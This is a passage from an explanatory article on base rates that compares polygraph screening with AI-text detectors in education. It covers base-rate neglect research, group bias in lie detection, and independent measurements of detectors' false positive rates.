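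The same polygraph test can therefore be useful to a detective but nearly useless for screening employees. Suppose its accuracy index is 0.80 and its threshold catches half of all liars. The National Research Council calculates that if other evidence puts the chance that a suspect is guilty at 50%, a failed test raises it to 81%. If one employee in 1,000 is a spy, a failed test raises the chance that an employee is a spy from 0.1% to only 0.4%. An examiner who has seen the test work well on criminal suspects can't infer that it will work in screening.

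Nobody knows the true base rate of spying, but we can set rough limits on it. The council noted in 2003 that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, it would be only 1 in 10,000. The base rate for minor breaches, such as telling a spouse about classified work, is surely much higher. An agency must therefore decide what it is looking for before it can estimate how rare that is and interpret its alarms.

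### Student essays are a different case

AI-text detectors are subject to the same arithmetic, but with very different base rates. Take 1,000 essays and a detector that flags 90% of AI-written essays and 1% of human ones. (Both rates are invented, and measured error rates vary a great deal.)

| Share of essays written by AI | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Chance that a flagged essay is by AI |
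|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 5 | 99% |
| 5% | 45 | 9.5 | 83% |
| 1% | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |

The number of human essays flagged only doubles from the top row to the bottom one. The chance that a flag is correct falls mainly because there are so few AI essays to catch. Where AI use is very common, the AI essays that pass are the bigger problem. In the top row, 50 of the 545 essays that pass, or 9%, are AI-written.

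Unlike spies, students who use AI are common. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports on a poll of 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the UK, 94% of whom said they used generative AI to help with assessed work. That figure doesn't measure how many essays contain AI text, because the most common use was to have concepts explained, which may leave nothing for a detector to find. A quarter of the students had generated text and edited it before including it, and 12% had included AI text directly, up from 3% in 2024.

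Students in the United States report somewhat less direct copying. In a survey of 1,003 college students across the country, Dartmouth (2026) found that 8% said they pasted in AI text with little editing, while 50% thought their peers did. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) call such gaps "striking" in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, the paper behind the survey. Students have a reason to understate their own cheating. But the 50% is the share of students who believe their peers do this, not an estimate of how many peers do, and a few well-known cheats in a class could persuade everybody.

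These surveys count students, but a detector tests essays. The UK poll counted students who had ever done these things, so a student who pasted AI text into one essay counts the same as one who always does. If the 12% did it in a quarter of their essays, only 3% of essays would contain text copied this way. The detector in the example would then be correct for 74% of the essays it flagged.

Many universities use Turnitin's software to check student work. Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026) reports that 19.4% of higher-education work in the United States exceeded the company's 80% threshold for AI use, compared with 10.2% in Australia and 9.8% in the UK. About half of the American work showed at least some AI writing.

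But Turnitin measured these shares with its own detector, so they include its false positives and leave out the AI text it missed. If q is the share of essays that a detector flags, then q = sb + f(1 − b), and solving for the base rate gives:

b = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 90% flags 9.8% of essays, as Turnitin's did in the UK. If its false positive rate is 1%, the true base rate is 9.9% and 91% of its flags are correct. If its false positive rate is 5%, the true base rate is 5.6% and 52% of its flags are correct. (Neither pair of error rates is Turnitin's.) A university can't tell which situation it is in from the share of essays flagged, so somebody has to measure the false positive rate on essays that humans are known to have written.

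Still, these surveys make it hard to argue that most of an AI-text detector's flags must be wrong because most flags in polygraph screening are. Base rates between 3% and 20% are far above the rate of spying, and a detector with a false positive rate of 1% would be right about most of the essays it flagged. An argument against such a detector would have to rest on its real error rates or on the harm done by the minority of flags that are wrong.

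The average base rate may also not apply to a particular case. A teacher who has watched a student draft an essay in class should start from a probability much lower than 10%. In an archive of essays from before 2020, practically every flag would be false. The base rate also depends on the rules. If a course allows students to polish their English with AI, a detector may correctly find AI text in an essay that broke no rule, much as the Department of Energy's examiners found lapses that their program was not meant to catch.

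Using a high base rate against an individual also raises a question of fairness. In the example where half the essays are AI-written, a flagged student has a 99% chance of having used AI. But the teacher would have put the chance at 50% before running the detector, purely because of what other students do. The detector itself multiplies the odds by s/f, or 90, whatever the base rate is.

### One honest student, forty essays

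For an honest student, the base rate makes no difference to the risk of a false accusation. Each essay has a 1% chance of a false flag in the example, however many classmates cheat. But students write many essays. If one student submits 40 during a degree and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is:

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.33

So a third of honest students would face at least one false flag. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 4% would. Fewer students will be accused than flagged if teachers look at other evidence before acting.

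False flags on the same student's essays are probably not independent. After one false flag, another on the student's next essay seems more likely, because people tend to keep their style. If a detector mistakes plain, predictable prose for AI writing, it will probably do so again with someone who always writes plainly.

If 1,000 honest students write 40 essays each, a detector with a 1% false positive rate will falsely flag about 400 of the 40,000 essays.

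- If every student has the same 1% risk on every essay, about 331 students get at least one false flag, and about 61 get two or more.
- If 50 students have a style that the detector flags 20% of the time and it never flags the other 950, nearly all of the 50 get at least one false flag. They get eight each on average.

Real detectors probably fall between these extremes. A published average can't distinguish them, so a university would need to test several essays by each of many writers to learn how concentrated the errors are.

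A flag is also weaker evidence against the students who receive most of the false positives. Suppose that 10% of essays are AI-written and the detector catches 90% of these, whoever submits them. On average, 91% of its flags are correct. But for the 50 students with the unlucky style, the false positive rate is 20%, so a flag multiplies the odds that an essay is AI-written by only 4.5 instead of 90. If these students use AI as often as others do, only a third of the flags on their work will be correct.

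A teacher who sees three flags on a student's work can reasonably rule out a mistake if the detector's errors are independent, because each flag multiplies the odds by 90. But if the errors come from the student's writing style, later flags mostly repeat the earlier mistake. The same problem can arise when an examiner repeats a polygraph test on someone who is truthful but very anxious.

### Why people overlook the base rate

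In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, the psychologists Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that a test for classifying patients is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than clinicians could make from the base rates alone. Nobody could check this for most published tests because, they complained, base rates were "virtually never reported".

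Polygraph screening fails their standard badly. In the example with ten spies, the lenient threshold gives the right verdict on about 99.5% of employees, which sounds impressive. An agency that tested nobody and assumed that everyone was loyal would be right about 99.9%. (An agency might still prefer the polygraph, because missing a spy may be much worse than suspecting a loyal employee, and a count of correct decisions treats the two errors as equal.)

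In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) showed that people can neglect base rates even when they know them. They gave 114 psychology graduate students a sketch of a student called Tom W., who was clever, tidy-minded and had little interest in other people, and asked them to rank nine fields by how likely he was to be studying each one. More than 95% ranked computer science above humanities and education, although a separate group had guessed that humanities and education had about three times as many students as computer science.

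The participants seem to have judged probability by resemblance. Their rankings almost exactly matched those of another group, whom Kahneman and Tversky had asked only how similar Tom was to a typical student in each field. Yet the first group had little faith in the sketch. It supposedly came from projective personality tests, and they guessed that predictions from such tests would pick the right field 23% of the time. With such weak evidence, they should have relied heavily on the size of each field.

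In another experiment, Kahneman and Tversky gave participants the base rates. They told 85 people that a set of 100 descriptions covered 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told 86 others that it covered 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the set, and estimated the chance that each man was an engineer.

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a man was an engineer should be 5.4 times higher for the people who believed that most of the men were engineers. If the other group answered 50%, this group should have answered 84%. The two groups' average answers were 50% and 55%.

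One of the descriptions, of a man called Dick, contained nothing relevant to his job, and the median answer was 50% in both groups. When Kahneman and Tversky gave no description at all, people correctly answered 30% or 70%, depending on their group. They knew how to use the base rate but ignored it when given worthless evidence. A security officer who knows that spies are very rare may likewise stop considering that fact once someone fails a polygraph test.

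People also go wrong by confusing two conditional probabilities. In a well-known puzzle, 85% of a city's cabs are blue and 15% are green. A witness to a hit-and-run says that the cab was green, and a test shows that the witness identifies either color correctly 80% of the time. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 green ones green and wrongly call 17 of the 85 blue ones green. The probability that the cab was green, given that the witness said so, is therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%. Many people answer 80%, which is instead the probability that the witness says "green" if the cab is green.

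Lawyers call a version of this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. The fallacy is to mistake the chance that an innocent person would match the evidence for the chance that a person who matches is innocent. A teacher would commit it by reasoning that because a detector flags only 1% of human essays, a flagged student must be 99% likely to have used AI. That figure is about right if half the essays are AI-written, but if only 1% are, the true figure is 48%.

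Psychologists disagree about how general base-rate neglect is. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, repeated the engineer-lawyer experiment but let participants draw the descriptions themselves, so they could see that the draw was random. The participants' answers came closer to those given by Bayes' theorem. In a second experiment, people judged how likely a soccer team was to win from its half-time score and its record that season, and they used the record about as much as they should. People may be better at using base rates when they believe the rates apply to the case, or when the subject is familiar.

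Gigerenzer has also questioned whether all the original answers were mistakes. On one view, probability describes how often something happens in a long series of cases, so there is no correct probability that Tom W., who is a single case, studies computer science. Even if this defense works for Tom W., it doesn't help an agency that flags 1,606 employees, because the share of them who are spies is a frequency.

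Other critics object that the experiments are artificial, because experimenters give people one number that is clearly the base rate and another that is clearly evidence about the individual, and real information seldom comes sorted in this way. Kahneman and Tversky's own results also do not support the claim that people always ignore base rates. Their participants used base rates when they had nothing else to go on, and the difference between 50% and 55%, though much too small, was statistically significant. It seems safer to say that people often give base rates too little weight.

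People reason better with counts than with percentages. In experiments that Gigerenzer and the psychologist Ulrich Hoffrage published in 1995, participants used correct Bayesian reasoning on about 16% of problems stated in percentages and 46% of the same problems stated in counts, so they still got more than half wrong with counts. Counts help because they include the base rate. If a reader is told "Out of 1,000 essays, the detector flags 9 by AI and 10 by students," they only have to divide 9 by 19 to find the chance that a flagged essay is by AI.

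A company that sells a detector could present its results like this, but it would have to assume a base rate. Participants in the experiments knew the base rate, whereas a teacher with a flagged essay usually has only the detector's score and a guess about how many students in the class use AI. The Dartmouth survey suggests that such guesses could be far off.

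## Do lie detectors make more errors about some groups of people?

An AI-text detector can repeatedly flag a student by mistake because the student's plain style resembles AI writing. The same can happen to a whole group if its innocent members tend to score higher than other innocent people for reasons unrelated to what the test is meant to detect.

### How one threshold produces two false positive rates

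Suppose that the scores of innocent people in group A form a bell curve, and an agency sets its threshold to flag 1% of them. The threshold is then 2.33 standard deviations above the group's average. (The standard deviation measures spread. About two thirds of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of the average.) If innocent people in group B score one standard deviation higher on average, the same threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above their average, so it flags about 9% of them. In general:

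false positive rate = 1 − Φ((t − m) / d)

Here t is the threshold, m and d are the average and standard deviation of the scores of the group's innocent members, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its average.

| Innocent people flagged in group A | In group B, if its average is 0.5 standard deviations higher | In group B, if its average is 1 standard deviation higher |
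|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 39% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

A more cautious threshold reduces false accusations in both groups, but group B receives a larger share of those that remain. The last column shows that members of group B are about four times as likely as members of group A to be wrongly flagged in the top row and 18 times as likely in the bottom row.

An overall error rate can hide these differences. If an agency tests 9,000 innocent people from group A and 1,000 from group B, the 1% threshold wrongly flags 90 people from group A and 92 from group B, and the agency could truthfully report an overall false positive rate of 1.8%.

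Error rates can differ between groups even when their average scores are the same. If group B had the same average as group A but its scores were spread one and a half times as widely, the threshold would flag 6% of group B's innocent members.

If guilty people in group B also score one standard deviation higher than guilty people in group A, raising group B's threshold by that amount makes each kind of error equally common in the two groups. But if they score no higher, the test is worse at telling guilty from innocent people in group B, and changing the threshold can't fix that.

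### Judging people by how they speak

People who judge lies without a machine seem to make more errors about some groups. In a 2013 experiment, the psychologists Da Silva and Leach showed about 50 undergraduates 30 video clips of people lying or telling the truth about a transgression. Some of the people in the clips spoke English as their first language and others as their second. The students tended to believe the native speakers and disbelieve the second-language speakers.

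Lim, Young and Brewer later filmed interviews with about 30 autistic and 30 non-autistic adults and showed them to more than a thousand people. The viewers rated truthful autistic speakers as more deceptive and less credible than truthful non-autistic ones. A likely reason in both cases is that people treat hesitation, an averted gaze or an unusual manner as signs of lying, and some honest people behave like that all the time. (AI-text detectors may make a related mistake with the writing of these two groups.)

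People judging whether someone is lying can be more lenient toward a group that suffers from prejudice. The Association for Psychological Science's *White People Show Race Bias When Judging Deception* describes three experiments in which people watched videos of Black and white students and decided who was lying. They judged the Black students truthful more often. White participants seemed to do this mainly because they did not want to be prejudiced. The association also reports a further experiment in which researchers tracked white participants' eyes. When the speaker was Black, the participants looked at the "lie" button sooner but ended up choosing "truth" more often.

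It is unclear how far this would apply to police officers, who have different motives and deal with different people. A bias toward belief also means the judges will miss more lies.

### Does comparing people with themselves solve the problem?

Polygraph examiners commonly argue that group differences don't bias the test, as Buckley and Senese (1991) do in *The Influence of Race and Gender on Specific Issue Polygraph Examinations*. The test compares each person's reactions to two kinds of question, so a group's higher blood pressure or lighter sweating affects both sets of reactions and shouldn't change the verdict.

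This argument has some support. *Structural inequities contribute to racial/ethnic differences in neurophysiological tone*, a study of people who had been through trauma, found lower resting skin conductance in Black participants than in white ones. But when the participants learned to associate a signal with a threat, the groups did not differ significantly in how strongly they reacted.

Others doubt that skin conductance can be measured equally well in everyone. Webb, Etter and Kwasa (2022), in *Addressing racial and phenotypic bias in human neuroscience methods*, warn that physical differences and the psychological effects of racism may influence the recordings. Whittaker, DeFalco and colleagues (2024), in *Racial biases in polygraphs and their legal implications*, argue that the recordings are less reliable for Black people and that courts should reconsider polygraph evidence or exclude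 it. If a group's reactions are harder to measure, comparing each person's reactions to different questions doesn't help, because all of those reactions are measured poorly.

Some individual differences may also remain after the comparison. The National Research Council describes two 1980 studies by Waid and Orne of people whose skin conductance often jumps for no apparent reason. When innocent, these people were more likely than others to be mistaken for liars. A 1994 study found no such effect, but it was a weak test because skin conductance detected lies no better than chance in that study.

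The examiners' argument fails if something makes innocent members of a group react more strongly to the relevant questions in particular. In its chapter on theory, the National Research Council suggests that stigma could do this. In experiments, African Americans' blood pressure rose more than other people's during difficult test items in a setting where negative stereotypes were likely. The experiments resembled polygraph examinations, with consent forms, sensors and a blood pressure cuff, although nobody asked the participants to lie. The effect appeared while people worked on a task but not while they rested, so it might also be stronger for some questions than others. An innocent Black suspect may fear that the examiner already thinks he is a robber, and a question about the robbery would arouse that fear more than one about petty theft at work.

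Past experience could have the same effect. The council notes that someone who has suffered from a false accusation may react to a relevant question with the same anger or fear they felt then. If police wrongly suspect members of one group more often, more of its innocent members will have such memories when they take the test.

### What the examiner already believes

A project at the University of Virginia tested part of this theory between 2011 and 2014, with $12,000 from the US National Science Foundation (award SES-1124393). Its physiological studies found no evidence that fear of being stereotyped biases polygraph results, according to the project report reproduced by Grantome, a database of research grants.

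The project did find confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as supporting what one already believes. In its survey experiments, background information about the person tested consistently influenced how people interpreted the chart. Judging by the earlier experiment on how expectations affect scoring, this bias may matter most in close cases.

The report gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so we can't tell how many close cases would change, or how large a stereotyping effect the physiological studies could have missed. The project seems to have been part of a doctoral dissertation on whether government decision-making technologies are neutral. In *Automating Administration?*, Sack summarizes the evidence as showing some forms of bias but often "surprisingly robust neutrality".

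Confirmation bias could produce unequal errors even if bodily reactions don't differ by race and the examiner isn't hostile. Suppose two innocent suspects produce the same ambiguous chart, but one has a record of arrests. An examiner who knows this may be more likely to see deception in that suspect's chart. A group whose members police arrest more often would then get more false positives. Hiding the suspect's file from whoever scores the chart would remove this source of error, but the examiner who gives the test could still influence the results.

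### Comparing polygraph results by race

The ACLU, an American civil liberties organization, reports that the magazine *Wired* obtained police records in which Black people failed polygraph tests disproportionately often. In those records, failure rates also varied a great deal between examiners, which is worrying in itself. But the difference in failure rates between groups doesn't establish a difference in errors, because the groups may have lied at different rates.

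Buckley and Senese also lacked ground truth for the 1,022 tests they collected, which a polygraph firm, John E. Reid and Associates, had given to suspects in 1984. Excluding inconclusive results, examiners judged 16% of white people and 21% of minorities deceptive. Buckley and Senese treated this as no difference because it was not statistically significant, but it only narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.052, where 0.05 would have counted). The data are compatible with anything from no gap to one of about ten percentage points. The gap between the sexes was much larger, with 29% of men and 9% of women judged deceptive. Without knowing who lied, we can't tell how much of either gap consists of errors.

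For a companion paper in the same journal issue, nine of the firm's examiners rescored 40 charts without knowing whose they were. The ground truth came from confessions. Half the charts belonged to Black people and half to white people, and accuracy was about 90% for both groups, excluding inconclusive results. But examiners wrongly judged truthful women deceptive in 16 of 90 readings, compared with 4 of 90 for truthful men. Truthful Black women had the worst results, with 9 wrong verdicts in 45 readings.

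Those 45 readings covered only five women. Nine examiners read each chart, so a single misleading chart could have accounted for all nine wrong verdicts. Buckley and Senese themselves thought the result was probably an anomaly. Most other studies of gender have found no reliable difference in accuracy, according to the National Research Council.

The largest published study of race and accuracy is by Reed (1993), in *Subcultural Report*, for the US Department of Defense Polygraph Institute. It covered 375 tests of soldiers and civilians, some of whom had committed a mock crime. Most of the examiners were students in a 14-week training course. These are the results for the innocent people:

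| | Black | White | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 46 | 86 | 38 |
| Cleared | 39% | 37% | 58% |
| Inconclusive | 37% | 36% | 34% |
| Wrongly judged deceptive | 24% | 27% | 8% |

Examiners did about equally well with Black and white people. The only significant difference Reed found was that Hispanic people had fewer false positives than white people. Reed suggested that this could be due to chance because the study made so many comparisons.

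In a foreword, the institute's director wrote that the results supported the hypothesis that race does not influence polygraph results. The study included too few innocent people to support that claim. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in false positive rates runs from 18 percentage points lower for Black people to 13 points higher. If the true rates had been 37% for Black people and 27% for white people, a study of this size would have had at most about a one in ten chance of finding a significant difference.

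Reed also pointed out that the students knew Black and Hispanic participants were no more likely than white ones to have committed the mock crime. Examiners in a real investigation might expect otherwise, and that bias could make an innocent suspect fail. Reed would attribute the bias to the examiner rather than the examination, but the examiner's choice of questions is part of the test.

An earlier set of 1,141 tests from the institute's training classes prompted Reed's study. Those tests, for which no full report exists, included 81 innocent Black people and 320 innocent white people. The National Research Council says that false positives were significantly more common among the innocent Black people. Reed reports that examiners were more likely to clear the innocent white people (p = 0.026), but people who were not cleared may have had inconclusive results instead of false positives.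 Reed doesn't give the size of the gap. There was no significant racial difference among the 740 guilty people.

This is the best evidence that polygraphs make more errors about innocent Black people, but it is weak. Reed's institute found the gap by looking back through data it had collected for another purpose, and the later study did not find it. But the later study had fewer innocent people of each race, so it can't rule out the gap.

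A more recent study, *Exploration into the Effect of Race on Polygraph Scores and Decisions* (Krapohl and Gary, 2004), tested a claim by Arther, the examiner whose technique police used in the Fusco case. Arther had told students that Black people's cardiovascular reactions were larger and more reliable than white people's. Krapohl and Gary compared the charts of 19 Black men and 34 white men, all confirmed liars, and found no significant difference. An experienced examiner who tried to guess each man's race from the cardiovascular trace was right 53% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. Krapohl and Gary left out truthful people because their database had too few confirmed cases, so the study doesn't show whether innocent Black men fail more often than innocent white men.

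A study that finds no significant gap is evidence of equal accuracy only if it was large enough to detect a gap that would matter. Researchers would need about 690 innocent people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 10% and 15%. Reed's study, the earlier training-class data and the 40 rescored charts together included 137 innocent Black people.

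## How often do AI-text detectors mistake human writing for AI?

In most independent tests from 2025 and 2026, the leading commercial detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of texts known to have been written without AI. One of them, Pangram, flagged about one in 1,000 or fewer. But these texts date from before ChatGPT, when hardly anyone could ask a chatbot to polish a draft.

### Better detectors since 2023

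The detectors that followed ChatGPT's release were poor. OpenAI published one in January 2023 that, by the company's own figures, caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. In one of the first independent comparisons, also in 2023, Debora Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 tools, and none reached 80% accuracy. The tools tended to misclassify AI text as human more often than the reverse.

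Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three newer commercial products: Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. For comparison, they included an open-source detector that OpenAI had trained on the output of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and had each of four language models write a matching passage for every one. In each genre, they gave each detector the threshold that maximized its sensitivity minus its false positive rate. These are the false positive rates:

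| Genre | Human passages | Average words | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Open-source detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 200 | 80 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 31% |
| Restaurant reviews | 100 | 133 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 52% |
| Blogs | 200 | 199 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 65% |
| News | 300 | 460 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 78% |
| Résumés | 192 | 790 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 69% |
| Novels | 1,000 | 967 | 0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 53% |

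The open-source detector would not have been useful at any threshold, since its accuracy index ranged from 0.40 to 0.78. The commercial detectors did worst on short reviews, probably because a short text gives them less evidence. On the roughly 160 passages of under 50 words, the highest false positive rate in any genre was 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero. Originality.ai returned no score for some of these passages. The samples are tiny, and GPTZero's 3.3% seems to come from one misclassified restaurant review out of 30.

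Choosing the best threshold for each genre makes the detectors look more accurate than they would be in practice. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, and a university can't know in advance which threshold would suit its students' essays. So Jabarian and Imas also tested the detectors with the same threshold for every genre. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1% and GPTZero flagged 0.7%. Pangram and GPTZero missed less than 3% of the AI passages from each of the four models, while Originality.ai missed between 3% and 37%, depending on the model.

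### Fixing the false positive rate first

A score of 0.5 may mean something different on each detector's scale, so using the same threshold isn't a fair comparison either. Jabarian and Imas propose a "policy cap" instead:

1. A university decides on the highest false positive rate it will tolerate.
2. It runs each detector on texts of known human origin and finds the lowest threshold that keeps false positives within the cap.
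3. It compares how much AI text the detectors miss at those thresholds.

The table shows the share of AI passages missed under three caps, from the easiest of the four language models to the hardest.

| Cap on false positives | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1–0.4% | 100% | 0.8–23% |
| 1% | 0.1–0.3% | 0.2–2.9% | 0.4–14% |
| 5% | 0–0.1% | 0.2–2.9% | 0–0.8% |

GPTZero's false positive rate was 0.7% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, which suggests that it scored nearly every passage close to 0 or 1, including the roughly 14 human passages it mistook for AI. Any threshold high enough to classify those passages as human also classified the AI text as human, which is why GPTZero missed 100% of it.

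The cap can also change which detector looks better, so a university needs to choose its cap before it chooses a detector. At 0.5%, Originality.ai beats GPTZero. At 1%, GPTZero misses less text from three of the four models, and at 5%, Originality.ai is ahead again.

Jabarian and Imas set the caps on the same passages they used to measure the results, so a detector might exceed its cap on new passages. The study also has too few human passages to test the 0.01% cap it reports, because one mistake in 1,992 is already 0.05%. Pangram's zero false positives are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15%. Half the human passages were excerpts from novels, and none were student essays.

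### Do the results hold for other texts?

Epoch AI tested the same three products in June 2026. Its 495 human passages, each about 500 words long, came from 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%. Of these, 16 were fiction, and its false positive rate on fiction was 10%. Jabarian and Imas had found a rate of 0.3% for the same company's detector on novels. The two tests used different versions or settings of the detector. They also used different kinds of fiction, since Epoch AI tested short stories while Jabarian and Imas tested novels from before 2000.

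Epoch AI mainly studied how much AI text the detectors miss. When it gave three leading language models a plain instruction, such as to write a short story about a lost dog, the detectors caught at least 99% of the results. It also showed the models five passages by one author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. The detectors missed the most imitations in scientific writing, between 24% and 29%. Other ways of disguising AI text can also make detectors miss more of it.

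Both studies used published or publicly posted writing. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detection in Russian, points out that the human texts in research on edited writing come from people who could write as they wished. Students usually have to answer a set question within a word limit, and nobody has measured how these constraints affect a detector's score.

Admissions essays are closer to what students submit. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) covers nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program in public policy, each with five essays of 250 to 500 words on set topics. Applicants wrote about half of the essays before ChatGPT was available. GPTZero confidently labeled 0.1–0.3% of these earlier essays as AI, depending on the year, and Pangram labeled at most 0.1%.

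Each applicant wrote five essays, so the share of applicants affected was higher than the share of essays. On average, GPTZero falsely flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. GPTZero's figure is about what we would expect if its mistakes were random, so there is little sign that the same few people received most of its false flags. But five essays per person are too few to rule out such a pattern among students who write 40.

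Isley and colleagues also had to remove headers, essay questions and formatting marks from the essays before testing them. This changed the verdict on 1,015 of the roughly 37,000 essays from all six years, 865 of them from AI to another verdict. Nobody knows how many of those essays were written by humans. But a teacher who uploads the whole file, including the question, may get AI flags more often than researchers did in the studies.

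Two other studies tested detectors on abstracts of research papers. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, ran Pangram on 5,000 abstracts from a leading scientific journal. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used 200 human texts from a public benchmark. The table gives the false positive rates from all six tests. For Jabarian and Imas, it uses the 0.5 threshold.

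| Test | Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages in six genres | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages by established writers | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays, 2020–2022 | 0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% | not tested |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 abstracts, 2009–2018 | 0.02% | not tested | not tested |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% | not tested |
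| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 texts from a benchmark | 0% | 0% | not tested |

Researchers outside the detector companies ran all these tests, whereas agencies that rely on the polygraph paid for most of the research on it. GPTZero did give Isley and colleagues free access to its software, and Karr and colleagues thank Pangram for the use of its software. The test results broadly support the companies' claims of false positive rates below 1%, with the clear exception of Originality.ai's result on fiction.

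The main weakness these tests share is the age and origin of their texts. Pangram's makers trained it on older human documents, which may include some of the public texts that researchers later used to test it. The admissions essays are valuable partly because they were private and so less likely to be in the training data.

None of the six tests included Turnitin. *Study finds detectors struggle to accurately identify amount of AI content* (Luckhurst, 2026) describes an experiment in which the researcher Lucky Atamhenwan ran 81 essays through Turnitin, which flagged none of the fully human ones. But even if 40 of the essays were fully human, a detector that wrongly flags 2% of human essays would have a 45% chance of flagging none of them.

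### A less favorable review

Other recent reports give a much worse impression of detectors. MercoPress' *New Research Raises Questions About the Accuracy of AI Detection Tools* (2026) describes a review of 90 studies, published in the journal *Discover Education* in October 2026. The review found false positives, problems with language differences and large disagreements between detectors. However, MercoPress doesn't give the review's error rates, and its article links to the website of a company that offers a detector. The studies date from 2020 to 2026, so some probably tested tools that no longer exist. The review is a good reason to distrust claims about detectors in general, but it doesn't reliably show how well any current product works.

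MercoPress also cites an experiment with 192 texts in which Originality.ai was right 69% of the time and Turnitin 61%. Some of the texts mixed human and AI writing, which may explain why these figures seem to conflict with the table above. According to the website Academic Jobs, Originality.ai recognized almost none of the mixed texts. If a quarter of the texts were mixed, a detector that misjudged all of those and no others would score only 75%. Overall accuracy therefore doesn't show how often a detector mistakes entirely human writing for AI.

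*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026), the largest study in this article, used 135,389 documents from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the three researchers. It tested 13 publicly available research detectors on manuscripts by non-native English speakers. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%, so no single error rate can describe AI-text detectors as a class. At their default settings, four detectors that rely on simple measures of word predictability flagged nearly everything. The 13 detectors did not include any of the commercial products in the table.

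### What happens when new models appear

A new language model can make a detector miss much more AI text, but it does not by itself raise the false positive rate, because human writing stays the same. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite up to 4,000 abstracts each, then trained their own detectors, with thresholds set to flag 1% of human abstracts.

Detectors trained only on text from a company's earlier models usually caught more than 85% of a new model's rewrites. But they caught only 27% of GPT-5's rewrites and 4% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model from 2026. These two models differed most in vocabulary from their companies' earlier models.

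Pangram's miss rate also varied by model, as it labeled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites as fully human, compared with 80% of Muse-Glimmer's. Pangram did much worse here than in Jabarian and Imas's test, partly because the models were rewriting human abstracts instead of composing new passages. Its low false positive rate protects honest writers, but its verdict that a text is human is weak evidence that no AI was involved.

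An institution might respond to new models by adding more detectors. Nakajima and Mizuno simulated this with 23 detectors, each trained on one model and with a false positive rate of about 1%. They counted an abstract as flagged if any detector flagged it. This caught nearly all the AI text, but it also flagged 12% of the human abstracts. A teacher who tries several detectors and acts on any flag also increases the risk of mistaking human writing for AI.

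A single detector trained on rewrites from all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts as AI-written, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

The detectors change too. On September 30, 2026, Pangram retired the version that both Epoch AI and Nakajima and Mizuno had tested. The University of Kentucky warns instructors that detectors' effectiveness often changes in much less than a semester, so even a recent test may have covered software that a university can no longer use.

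### Is recent human writing really human?

Texts written before ChatGPT give researchers better ground truth than most polygraph field studies have, but they show little about how people write now. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) suggests that language models subtly influence their users. If people pick up a chatbot's writing habits, detectors could begin to flag what those people write without AI.

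False positives are hard to measure in recent published texts because nobody knows how many of the authors used AI. In a study by Karr and colleagues, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the abstracts from 2013–2015, but they flagged 15% and 9%, respectively, of those from 2023–2025. Pangram flagged 2% of abstracts in chemistry and 27% in theology, which Karr and colleagues take as evidence that detectors treat academic fields differently.

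AI use seems more likely than theologians' usual style to explain most of the gap. If their style were the problem, the detectors should have flagged some of the 74 older theology abstracts, but neither flagged any. To be certain, researchers would need new texts that they had watched people write.

### Writing that a person drafts and a model polishes

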